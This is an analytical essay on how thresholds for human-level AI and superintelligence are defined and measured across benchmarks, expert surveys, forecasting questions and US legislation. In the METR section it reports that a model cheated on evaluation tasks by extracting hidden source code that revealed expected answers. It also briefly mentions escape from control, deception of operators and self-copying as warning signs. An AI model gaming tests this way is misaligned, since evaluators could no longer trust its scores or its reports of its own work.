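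The word "expert" is also vague. All 11 researchers had a doctorate or at least five years of equivalent experience, but only seven met the preferred criteria, which included having used the relevant design tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, which asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualified them, how the developers recruited and motivated them, how much time and which tools they had, and how uncertain their scores are. If people don't try hard, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently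 and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Romero and colleagues want to replace narrow samples with the whole world's population. They start with tests that have known human results, such as the PISA tests for 15-year-olds, and ask a language model to estimate what share $p$ of all people would answer each question correctly. The difficulty of the question is then

$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that only one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. The best versions of the method predicted a full sample's results from a subgroup's with small errors. But nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so a threshold set this way would depend on a language model's guess about how people would perform.

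### Why an IQ score means something different for a language model

IQ tests have unusually good baselines, because their publishers test about 2,000 people to set the scale. But giving such a test to a language model and looking up its IQ in the publisher's tables may be misleading.

The lookup is already a problem, because each age group has its own table and a model has no age. The model's training data may also have included the questions or close copies of them, which is why Burnell and colleagues want AI tests to use private questions.

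The bigger problem is what the score indicates about everything else. Psychologists assume that a person's score on part of a test depends on an underlying ability in roughly this way:

$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

- $X_i$ is the score on part $i$ of the test.
- $\xi$ is the ability that the test is meant to measure, in SDs from the human average.
- $\tau_i$ is the score expected from someone of average ability.
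- $\lambda_i$ is how much the score rises with each extra SD of ability.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is chance.

The test compares two groups fairly only if $\tau_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the same in both, a condition called measurement invariance. Suppose that people of average ability score 10 out of 20 on vocabulary and that each SD of ability adds 2 points. By this human scale, a model that scores 18 would be 4 SDs above average, with an IQ of 160. But the model has read far more text than any person, so a model with average reasoning ability might also score above 10. If it would score 16, and each SD still adds 2 points, the model that scores 18 is 1 SD above average, with an IQ of 115.

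*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that researchers check for invariance even when they move a test from one group of people to another. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) shows that a personality test failed this check when language models took it. That result doesn't prove that IQ tests fail too, but anyone who wants to treat a model's IQ like a person's has to show that IQ tests pass.

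Without that evidence, a model's IQ of 130 means only that it did as well on the questions as a person at about the 98th percentile. A person with that score will probably learn a new job quickly, but the model might be unable to remember yesterday's instructions.

### Two human levels on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The average score usually quoted for people is 60 percent, but every puzzle was solved by at least two people, so "human level" could also mean 100 percent.

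For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 members of the public, who earned 115 to 150 dollars for a 90-minute session plus 5 dollars for each correct puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in February 2026, which is above or below the human level depending on how human performance is measured.

| Way of counting human results | Human level | Did 84.6 percent pass? |
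|---|---|---|
| Usual quoted average | 60 percent | yes |
| All attempts, including at puzzles later dropped | 62 percent | yes |
| All attempts, after selection and checking | 66 percent | yes |
| Attempts grouped by puzzle | 75 percent | yes |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100 percent | no |

Grouping by puzzle can change an average substantially. If four of ten people solve one puzzle and two of two solve another, 50 percent of the 12 attempts succeed. But the two puzzles' success rates are 40 and 100 percent, which average to 70 percent.

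The 100 percent is guaranteed because Chollet and colleagues removed every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. It also isn't any one person's score, since between two and ten people tried each puzzle and different people could have solved each one. For the earlier ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles and together solved all of them.

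A machine would benefit from the same rule. A system with an even chance of solving any puzzle would score about 50 percent with one attempt at each. With ten independent attempts at each, it would solve about 99 percent of the puzzles at least twice. More attempts also help people. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that 98.8 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each, and the researchers expected the share to rise if they asked 1,000 people.

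The 100 percent figure is good evidence that the puzzles are fair, which is why Chollet and colleagues wanted it. As a threshold for one system, it is closer to a group's level than a person's. The average matches "typical human" better, provided the forecast or study specifies which average. In May 2025, the best models Chollet and colleagues listed scored only 3 percent, so machines passed all the averages within about nine months.

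### How the test set-up changes the machine's score

ARC-AGI-3, the successor, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests of 486 people on 414 candidate games. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level of a game, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If ten people try a level and only four finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions, the baseline is 35. A system that finishes in 35 actions matches the "median human" but does better than eight of the ten people who tried.

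OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

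| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

OpenAI had reported earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same two features greatly improved the results of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

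ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and thinks that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier and didn't have to rely on written notes. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

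The more tools a system has, the harder it is to judge whether comparing it with people is fair. ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run its own programs, including a maze solver. The human players couldn't do this and didn't even have a scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when it gets better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

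### Three scores for one model that cheated

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures them in human working time. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Then it tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which has roughly this form:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a professional $t$ hours, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The "50 percent time horizon", $h$, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1, the model has a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour task.

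GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
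| Counts as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

If a law applied to systems with a horizon of at least 40 hours, a working week, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule and covered under the other two. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. A 24-fold increase would take about 20 months at the pace METR had measured since 2023, when horizons doubled every 131 days.

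METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model can do the work, since a programmer who copies the answer hasn't shown that she can write the program. The rule can mislead someone worried about danger, because breaking into a test's hidden files also takes skill.

Refusals raise a similar question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks, and they treated the refusal as missing data rather than a failure. This is reasonable for measuring what the model can do, but an employer who needs all eight tasks done might count it as a failure.

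### Why measurement fails near the top

The best people are scarce and expensive. If only 50 people in the world can do a task, a baseline of 20 people requires two in every five of them. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts cost an average of 9,123 dollars per attempt, including computing, with salary allowed for at 119 dollars an hour. At that hourly rate, having three experts each spend a month (160 hours) on each of 30 tasks would cost about 1.7 million dollars in wages alone.

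Researchers therefore often estimate how long people would take. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that should take a professional eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five. Experts' estimates can be quite wrong even for short tasks. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of office work such as consulting and law, experts expected a sample of tasks to take 1.70 hours on average, 24 percent more than the 1.37 hours people actually needed. For tasks that take weeks, the error could be much larger, and it would go undetected without measured times.

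Measuring how long people take also involves choices. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours and a fourth fails, the geometric mean is $\sqrt[3]{1 \times 2 \times 8}$, or about 2.5 hours. The ordinary average is 3.7 hours, and neither figure includes the person who failed. The professionals are new to the task, like a contractor on the first day, so METR thinks someone who already knew the project would be faster.

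Good human times can't fix a test that has become too easy, because a curve can show where a model starts to fail only if the model fails some of the tasks. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Once METR left out the cheating, its interval for Sol ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from under two working days to more than five working years, so the long tasks established little. Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, though neither model had changed.

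Graders also become a problem once a system can do things that they can't. Suppose that a system gives correct answers with probability $s$ and that graders judge each answer correctly with probability $a$. The share of answers that they mark as correct is

$$sa + (1-s)(1-a)$$

If the graders are right 80 percent of the time, a system that is right 95 percent of the time scores 77 percent, and one that is right 99 percent of the time scores 79.4 percent. The second system makes a fifth as many mistakes, but its score is only 2.4 points higher. In practice, the graders' mistakes won't be random. They are most likely to reject correct answers that are too original for them and accept wrong ones that sound convincing, so a system could gain more by becoming more persuasive than by becoming more accurate.

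### What people can still check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Few people can quickly work out which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can check that 83 and 97 do.

Formal proofs are the best example in research. If a system writes a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, a computer program can check every step, however brilliant or strange the proof is. Neither the program nor the people who run it need to be as capable as the system. The people do have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem will also pass, but checking the statement is usually much easier than finding the proof.

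Forecasts that come due are also easy to check. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16. A person who could never have made the forecast can still calculate its score. But scores depend heavily on luck. If a system beats the best human forecasters by an average of 0.02 per question, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 400 independent questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error. If the questions are about events ten years away, the forecasts can't be scored until then.

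Experiments can provide a check in days or weeks. Jaffe and Sherburn scored each attempt by how well the resulting AI model did on data the participant hadn't seen, so no expert had to judge the ideas. They also designed most tasks so that the best possible score was far above what experts reach. Opus 5.5 matched the expert baseline's result with less than half as much computing, a "compute multiplier" of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average attempt cost $282, about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

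Even with such clean scoring, the trend depends on what is compared. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier had doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts, without accounting for compute, had doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period since 2023. A forecaster could use the same experiments to argue either that human AI researchers were about to fall far behind or that they had several more years.

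Clear scoring also helps the machine. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, its compute multiplier fell from 1.12, slightly above the expert baseline, to 0.54, well below it. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The lower figure is also probably unfair to the model, because the experts had been able to see their scores. But real research seldom comes with a scoring rule. Similarly, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole than when a program scored it.

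Proofs, forecasts and experiments cover only part of what definitions of superintelligence include. Bostrom's 1998 definition, for example, also includes general wisdom and social skills. If a system advises a government to reject a peace treaty and the government does so, historians may still disagree fifty years later about whether the advice was good, and nobody will have seen the result of signing it.

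## Writing the threshold into a forecast question or a law

The wording of a forecast question can move the answer by 15 years, even when the same people respond. In 2009, researchers asked 21 participants at an AGI conference when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of three milestones, any of which someone might call human-level AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the results as 2030 for passing a nine-year-old's exams, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

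### Every task or every job

AI Impacts compared two versions of the threshold question in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them, picked at random, when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. Both versions were about what machines could do, whether or not employers chose to use them.

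The combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. If one reads the questions literally, the date for occupations can't be later than the date for tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks. Yet it was 69 years later. In the previous year's survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the respondents probably don't explain the gap in their answers. Respondents may picture small, separate chores when they read "task" and a surgeon's whole working life when they read "occupation". Those who got the version about occupations had also just estimated dates for particular jobs, which may have made them more cautious. The claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" reflects only one of two answers to nearly the same question.

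### The same wording put to different people

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom gave four groups the same questions, inviting 549 people and getting 170 responses. They asked when high-level machine intelligence, AI at least as good as a typical human at most professions, would exist. Then they asked how likely it was that, within two years or within 30 years of that point, there would be AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

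| Group | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence within 2 years of it | Within 30 years of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49 percent | 2048 | 10 percent | 60 percent |
| Conferences on AGI | 65 percent | 2040 | 15 percent | 90 percent |
| Greek AI association | 10 percent | 2050 | 5 percent | 55 percent |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 percent | 2050 | 5 percent | 50 percent |
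| Everyone | 31 percent | 2040 | 10 percent | 75 percent |

All figures after the response rates are medians. The groups' dates were only ten years apart, but their estimates for superintelligence within 30 years ranged from 50 to 90 percent. The widely quoted overall figure of 75 percent depends on who replied. People from the AGI conferences, who tend to think AGI is a sensible goal, supplied 72 of the 170 responses. If the Greek researchers had replied at the same rate as they did, the overall figure would probably have been lower.

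The wording was unclear even in this survey. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a "typical human" is, though they eventually agreed to answer. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", since "most professions" might mean most entries on a list or the professions that most people work in. If two of an economy's ten professions employ 70 percent of all workers, a machine that masters only those two can do the work of most people but only a fifth of the professions.

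### What current forecasts ask

Forecasts now in circulation differ in both their wording and the people who made them. The forecasting site Metaculus has two popular questions. The one on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test of the kind once used for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- a set of sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, with 90 percent correct;
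- the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at the 75th percentile of students;
- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with all 24 rooms explored in less than 100 hours of play.

The question on the "first general" AI system replaces these with a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine, a broad exam, a programming test and a task in which a robot assembles a model Ferrari. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) (superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) instead requires AGI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

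| Forecast | What the AI must do | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI (July 2026) | pass four fixed tests | about 1,800 site users | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" AI (July 2026) | pass four harder tests, one with a robot | about 1,900 site users | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | superforecasters | 2047 |
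| Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | the same | experts | 2050 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | every task | AI researchers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | every occupation | AI researchers | 2116 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its panel thought 80 percent likely. A 50 percent chance of arrival by 2050 under that assumption is only about a 40 percent chance overall, so the year with an even chance overall is later than 2050.

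Given the same wording, the institute's experts and superforecasters differ by three years. The two Metaculus questions probably share many forecasters, so most of the four-year gap between them should come from the wording, including the robot requirement. The 18-year gap between October 2032 and 2050 is harder to explain because both the definition and the forecasters differ. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give both definitions to the same panel or randomly assign one to each respondent, as AI Impacts did.

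None of the Metaculus tests measures superintelligence, and some of their requirements have little to do with ability. For example, the system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, which a company that trained its model on much of the internet would find hard to prove. So a forecast for "weakly general" AI is partly a forecast of whether anyone will choose to build and test a system that fits the rules.

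### Definitions in American bills

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely. The definition is demanding and vague, but this matters little in a petition because the signatories only have to agree on what they want to prevent. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the call for a ban, but not the definition, in a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*).

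A law that creates duties or crimes needs more precision, and two American bills try to provide it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill a year later. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold than the definition that Common Dreams quoted on 23 September in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

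| Document | Humans to match or beat | Share of tasks | Margin | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | all humans | "essentially all" | "significantly" | none |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | unstated | "most domains or tasks" | a tie is enough | must also act autonomously for long periods and may be able to modify itself to escape control |
| Sanders and Casar, first summary | unstated | "a broad range" | a tie is enough | or able to disempower humanity |
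| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | unstated | "most domains" | any | or able to destroy or disempower humanity |

Suppose a system performs exactly as well as the median adult at everything. If "human" means the median adult, this system is superintelligent under Sanders and Casar's first summary, which covers systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, but not under their later wording, which requires a system to exceed them. If "human" means the best person in each field, the system meets neither definition. Hawley and Blumenthal's performance standard is closer to what most writers call AGI, though their other conditions could exclude a brilliant system that can't change itself.

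The choice of which humans to compare AI with matters in Sanders and Casar's bill because some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a defence lawyer would surely ask which humans the bill means. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the banned traits by the sponsors' own account. That objection is strong if the standard is matching the typical adult, but much weaker if the standard is the best human in most fields. The sponsors could answer it by adding a clause that sets the higher standard.

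### What a computing threshold solves

Hawley and Blumenthal avoided much of this difficulty by attaching no duties to their definition of superintelligence. Their Senate bill would instead apply to developers who train a system with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those developers would have to take part in a government testing programme and hand over their code, data and model weights on request, or pay at least a million dollars a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether any system might become superintelligent.

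Sanders and Casar also use a computing threshold for their temporary pause on advanced AI. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it is $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth as high. Developers can estimate how much computing a training run needs before they start it, so they can tell whether the rule applies without testing a system or choosing a human to compare it with.

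But computing is only a rough guide to ability. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. In a little over two years, a developer could match a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today with fewer than $10^{25}$, without reaching either threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lets the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it before it took effect, which could take longer than two years.

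### When every AI system is "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026, the American government adopted a different meaning, using the term as another name for artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake, and said that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence the next day. A week after the speech, Trump signed an order that makes federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* contains the full text of the order.

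The order gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* paraphrases that meaning as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. Spam filters and programs that recommend films both qualify. The order says that the capabilities of the latest systems "increasingly represent" a new era, but its definition doesn't require a system to have any of them.

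The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition, but none appears to have followed by late November. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that only Congress can change the statute and that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. The order creates no obligations for companies, but Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, will make the term mandatory. According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a binding rule would probably need a formal process and might violate the constitutional right to free speech.

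Sanders and Casar's definition hasn't become law either. Landes reported after the November elections that their companion bills were still in committee. Democrats won both houses of Congress in those elections, which improves the bills' chances, although Trump could veto them.

A regulator can't use a term that covers all AI to pick out the systems that matter. Suppose a country has 50,000 AI systems, of which 20 are among the world's most capable, and its inspectors can run 100 tests a year. If the law requires them to inspect "superintelligence" in the order's sense and they choose systems at random, each of the 20 has a one in 500 chance of being tested that year. If the definition covered only those 20, the inspectors could test each one five times a year.

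Forecasters also lose a useful term. A question such as "Will the US government say that it uses superintelligence by 2030?" might have seemed clear in 2025. Under the order, agencies have used it since September 2026, so anyone who bet on "yes" could cite a spam filter to claim they had won.

### When nobody can test the threshold

A demanding definition also fails if there is no reliable test for it. If a law set its threshold at the level of Genewein and colleagues' hypothetical group of experts, companies that believed their systems were below it could reasonably continue, and the government would struggle to prove them wrong. A ban on development adds another problem, because someone must predict a system's ability before it exists.

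An imperfect test can also produce many false alarms. Suppose one model in 50 is above the threshold, and a test gives the wrong result for 10 percent of models on either side. Among 1,000 models, 20 are above the threshold, and the test identifies 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 models below the threshold. About 84 percent of the flagged models are therefore harmless by the law's standard. This might be acceptable if a flag leads to a second inspection, but not if it leads to a prison sentence.

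Sanders and Casar's alternative condition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, refers directly to the danger that worries them and involves no comparison with humans. But nobody can safely test for that ability directly, so inspectors would have to rely on signs such as whether a system can copy itself to other computers, deceive its operators or break into power stations. The bill would be easier to enforce if it listed such signs and the score required for each.

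The phrase "can easily be modified" appears in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and in Sanders and Casar's first summary, and it needs similar care. When testers changed the software around GPT-6 Astra, its score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 98.6 percent at the same level of effort. A law that sets a threshold between those scores should specify how much time and money a modification can take and still count as easy.

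### Thresholds based on abilities or effects

A law or forecast can also leave out the human level and ask whether AI can do something that matters.

One example of a threshold is the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a stage at which AI could replace the whole coding staff of a project that is building AGI. This threshold avoids questions about wisdom, social skill and the smartest human alive, and the AGI project can measure the work of its own staff. It misses dangers that don't depend on coding. It also leaves out the rest of research, so AI may reach it long before AI progress becomes much faster, or after that happens.

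Suppose coding takes up a fraction $f$ of the work on a research project, and AI does that part $s$ times as fast. If the rest of the work doesn't change, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $f$ at 0.4 and coding ten times as fast, the project runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only 1.7, so an automated coder wouldn't double the speed of research in this project. In another project, AI might make 80 percent of the work three times as fast without being able to replace anyone, and the project would run 2.1 times as fast.

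A doubling of research speed may therefore be a good threshold for someone worried about an intelligence explosion. It covers every way AI might help, including ones nobody has thought of, whether or not the AI resembles a person. But somebody has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. If a laboratory makes progress 2.4 times as fast as two years earlier but has also expanded its staff and computers by half, AI may account for a factor of only 1.6. The measure also misses a system that is dangerous in the hands of criminals but useless to researchers.

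Companies already use thresholds for particular dangers. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The threshold doesn't refer to human skill, and researchers can test whether a model reaches it by using copies of real systems. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level, so the company had to act on a danger without first deciding whether the model was smarter than humans.

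The level has weaknesses as a model for legislation. OpenAI wrote the definition, could change it, and judged its own product against it. Words such as "many" and "well-defended" leave room for argument. A threshold for hacking doesn't cover a system that excels at designing viruses or manipulating voters, so a law needs a list of abilities. That list may omit the ability that turns out to matter. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by requiring a yearly review and using a computing threshold to decide which systems inspectors must examine. For most laws, this combination seems better than a single threshold for superintelligence.

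### A full question about 2035

Forecasters may still want to know when AI will surpass people in general. "AI surpasses human intelligence by 2035" leaves all six choices open and doesn't make clear whether December 2035 counts. Here is one way to complete it.

*Will an AI system pass this test by 31 December 2035?*

1. **Tasks.** In early 2027 the judge draws 100 occupations by lot from the US government's list, leaving out mainly physical ones, and divides them into two sets of 50. Experienced workers write one task for each occupation. In each set, 40 tasks take up to eight hours, and ten take up to 40 hours spread over four weeks. The judge keeps all of them secret.
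2. **Comparison group.** For each task, the judge recruits 100 people with at least five years' experience in the occupation, and pays them their usual wage plus a bonus for good work.
3. **Margin.** In each set, the system must score above the 90th percentile of the group on at least 45 tasks and below the median on no more than two. It attempts the second set only if it passes the first.
4. **Aids.** People may use the internet and ordinary software, but no generative AI. The system may use the same internet access and software, and may not have human help.
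5. **Date and enhanced people.** The people take the tests in the second half of 2027, and their results remain the standard until 2035. Nobody in the group may have an implant, or have undergone genetic selection or editing, intended to improve their thinking. An enhanced person doesn't count as an AI system.
6. **Measurement.** The system runs on the judge's computers and gets one attempt at each task. The judge counts cheating and refusals as failures. Three graders score each piece of work without knowing whether a person or a machine did it, and the middle score counts. Each developer may enter one system a year.
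7. **Judge.** METR runs the test. If it declines or closes, the UK government's AI Security Institute takes over.
8. **Disputes.** Anyone may object within 30 days of a result. The forecasting site and the developer each choose one expert, and those two choose a third. The panel decides by majority within 90 days, and only on whether the judge followed these rules. If the judge broke them, the panel orders a new test on the affected tasks.
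9. **No result.** If no system passes by the deadline, the answer is "no". If the judge never collects the human results, or stops offering the test, the site cancels the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute also uses the 90th percentile, but this requirement covers 45 of 50 occupations instead of every one. Drawing the occupations by lot stops whoever writes the threshold from choosing those that favour one side. The limit on scores below the median prevents a system from passing if it does very badly at several jobs. A limit of zero would be too strict, because a system with a 2 percent chance of falling below the median on any one task would do so at least once in 64 percent of sets of 50 tasks, assuming the results are independent.

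The second set of tasks makes it less likely that a system passes by luck. A system that beats the 90th percentile on only 80 percent of all such tasks shouldn't pass, but it has about a 5 percent chance of reaching 45 out of 50. If developers enter ten systems like that, the chance that at least one passes the first set is 39 percent, and the chance that at least one passes both sets is about 2 percent.

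Each set contains up to 720 hours of tasks, and 100 people do each task, so the two sets need up to 144,000 hours of work. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for AI researchers, wages would total about $17 million. Most occupations pay less, but a government would probably still have to fund the test. Using 25 people per task would cost a quarter as much but double the typical error in the 90th percentile, from about 0.17 to 0.34 SDs.

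The clause on enhanced people makes no difference in this question, because the first children born after embryo selection for intelligence will still be far too young to take part in 2027. It would matter if somebody copied the question with a 2080 deadline and tested a new group of people. Without the clause, that author would have switched to a comparison group that changes over time, perhaps without noticing.

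A system could pass this test and still be worse at chemistry than the best chemist, or worse at designing an airliner than a large company. It would have surpassed most professionals in most mental work, which is one reasonable meaning of "surpasses human intelligence" but less than superintelligence. To ask about superintelligence, the question writer could replace the 90th percentile with the best of the 100 people and require a margin, such as finishing in a tenth of the time.

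### Judging Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 hasn't passed, because the judge won't collect the human results until 2027. It outperformed the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of AI experiment design, which suggests that it could beat the 90th percentile in at least some technical occupations. But it refused one of the eight tasks. At that rate, it would refuse about six tasks in a set of 50, and the rules allow only five failures.

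Eight AI research tasks are a poor guide to tax accounting or teaching, where refusals may be much rarer. The four-week tasks look like a bigger obstacle, because language models have been weak at learning from earlier work and remembering it. If Opus 5.5 scored below the median on three of those ten tasks, it would fail however well it did on the other 47. It would probably fail today, although no one has tested it on anything close to the full range of occupations.

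The same model gets a different verdict under almost every other definition.

| Definition | Does Claude Opus 5.5 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Executive order of September 2026 | yes, as does a spam filter |
| Sanders and Casar's first summary, compared with the median adult | probably |
| Sanders and Casar's later wording, compared with the median adult | arguable, and it depends on how one divides mental work into domains |
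| Sanders and Casar's later wording, compared with the best human in each domain | almost certainly not |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | arguable, especially the condition about modifying itself |
| The 2035 question | not yet, and it would probably fail |
| Statement on Superintelligence | no |

The rows for Sanders and Casar leave out their alternative condition about disempowering humanity, which would need separate evidence. A developer could change the answer to the 2035 question without making the model more capable. The rules let Anthropic enter a version that refuses less, and if Opus 5.5 fell short of 45 tasks only because of refusals, that version would pass.
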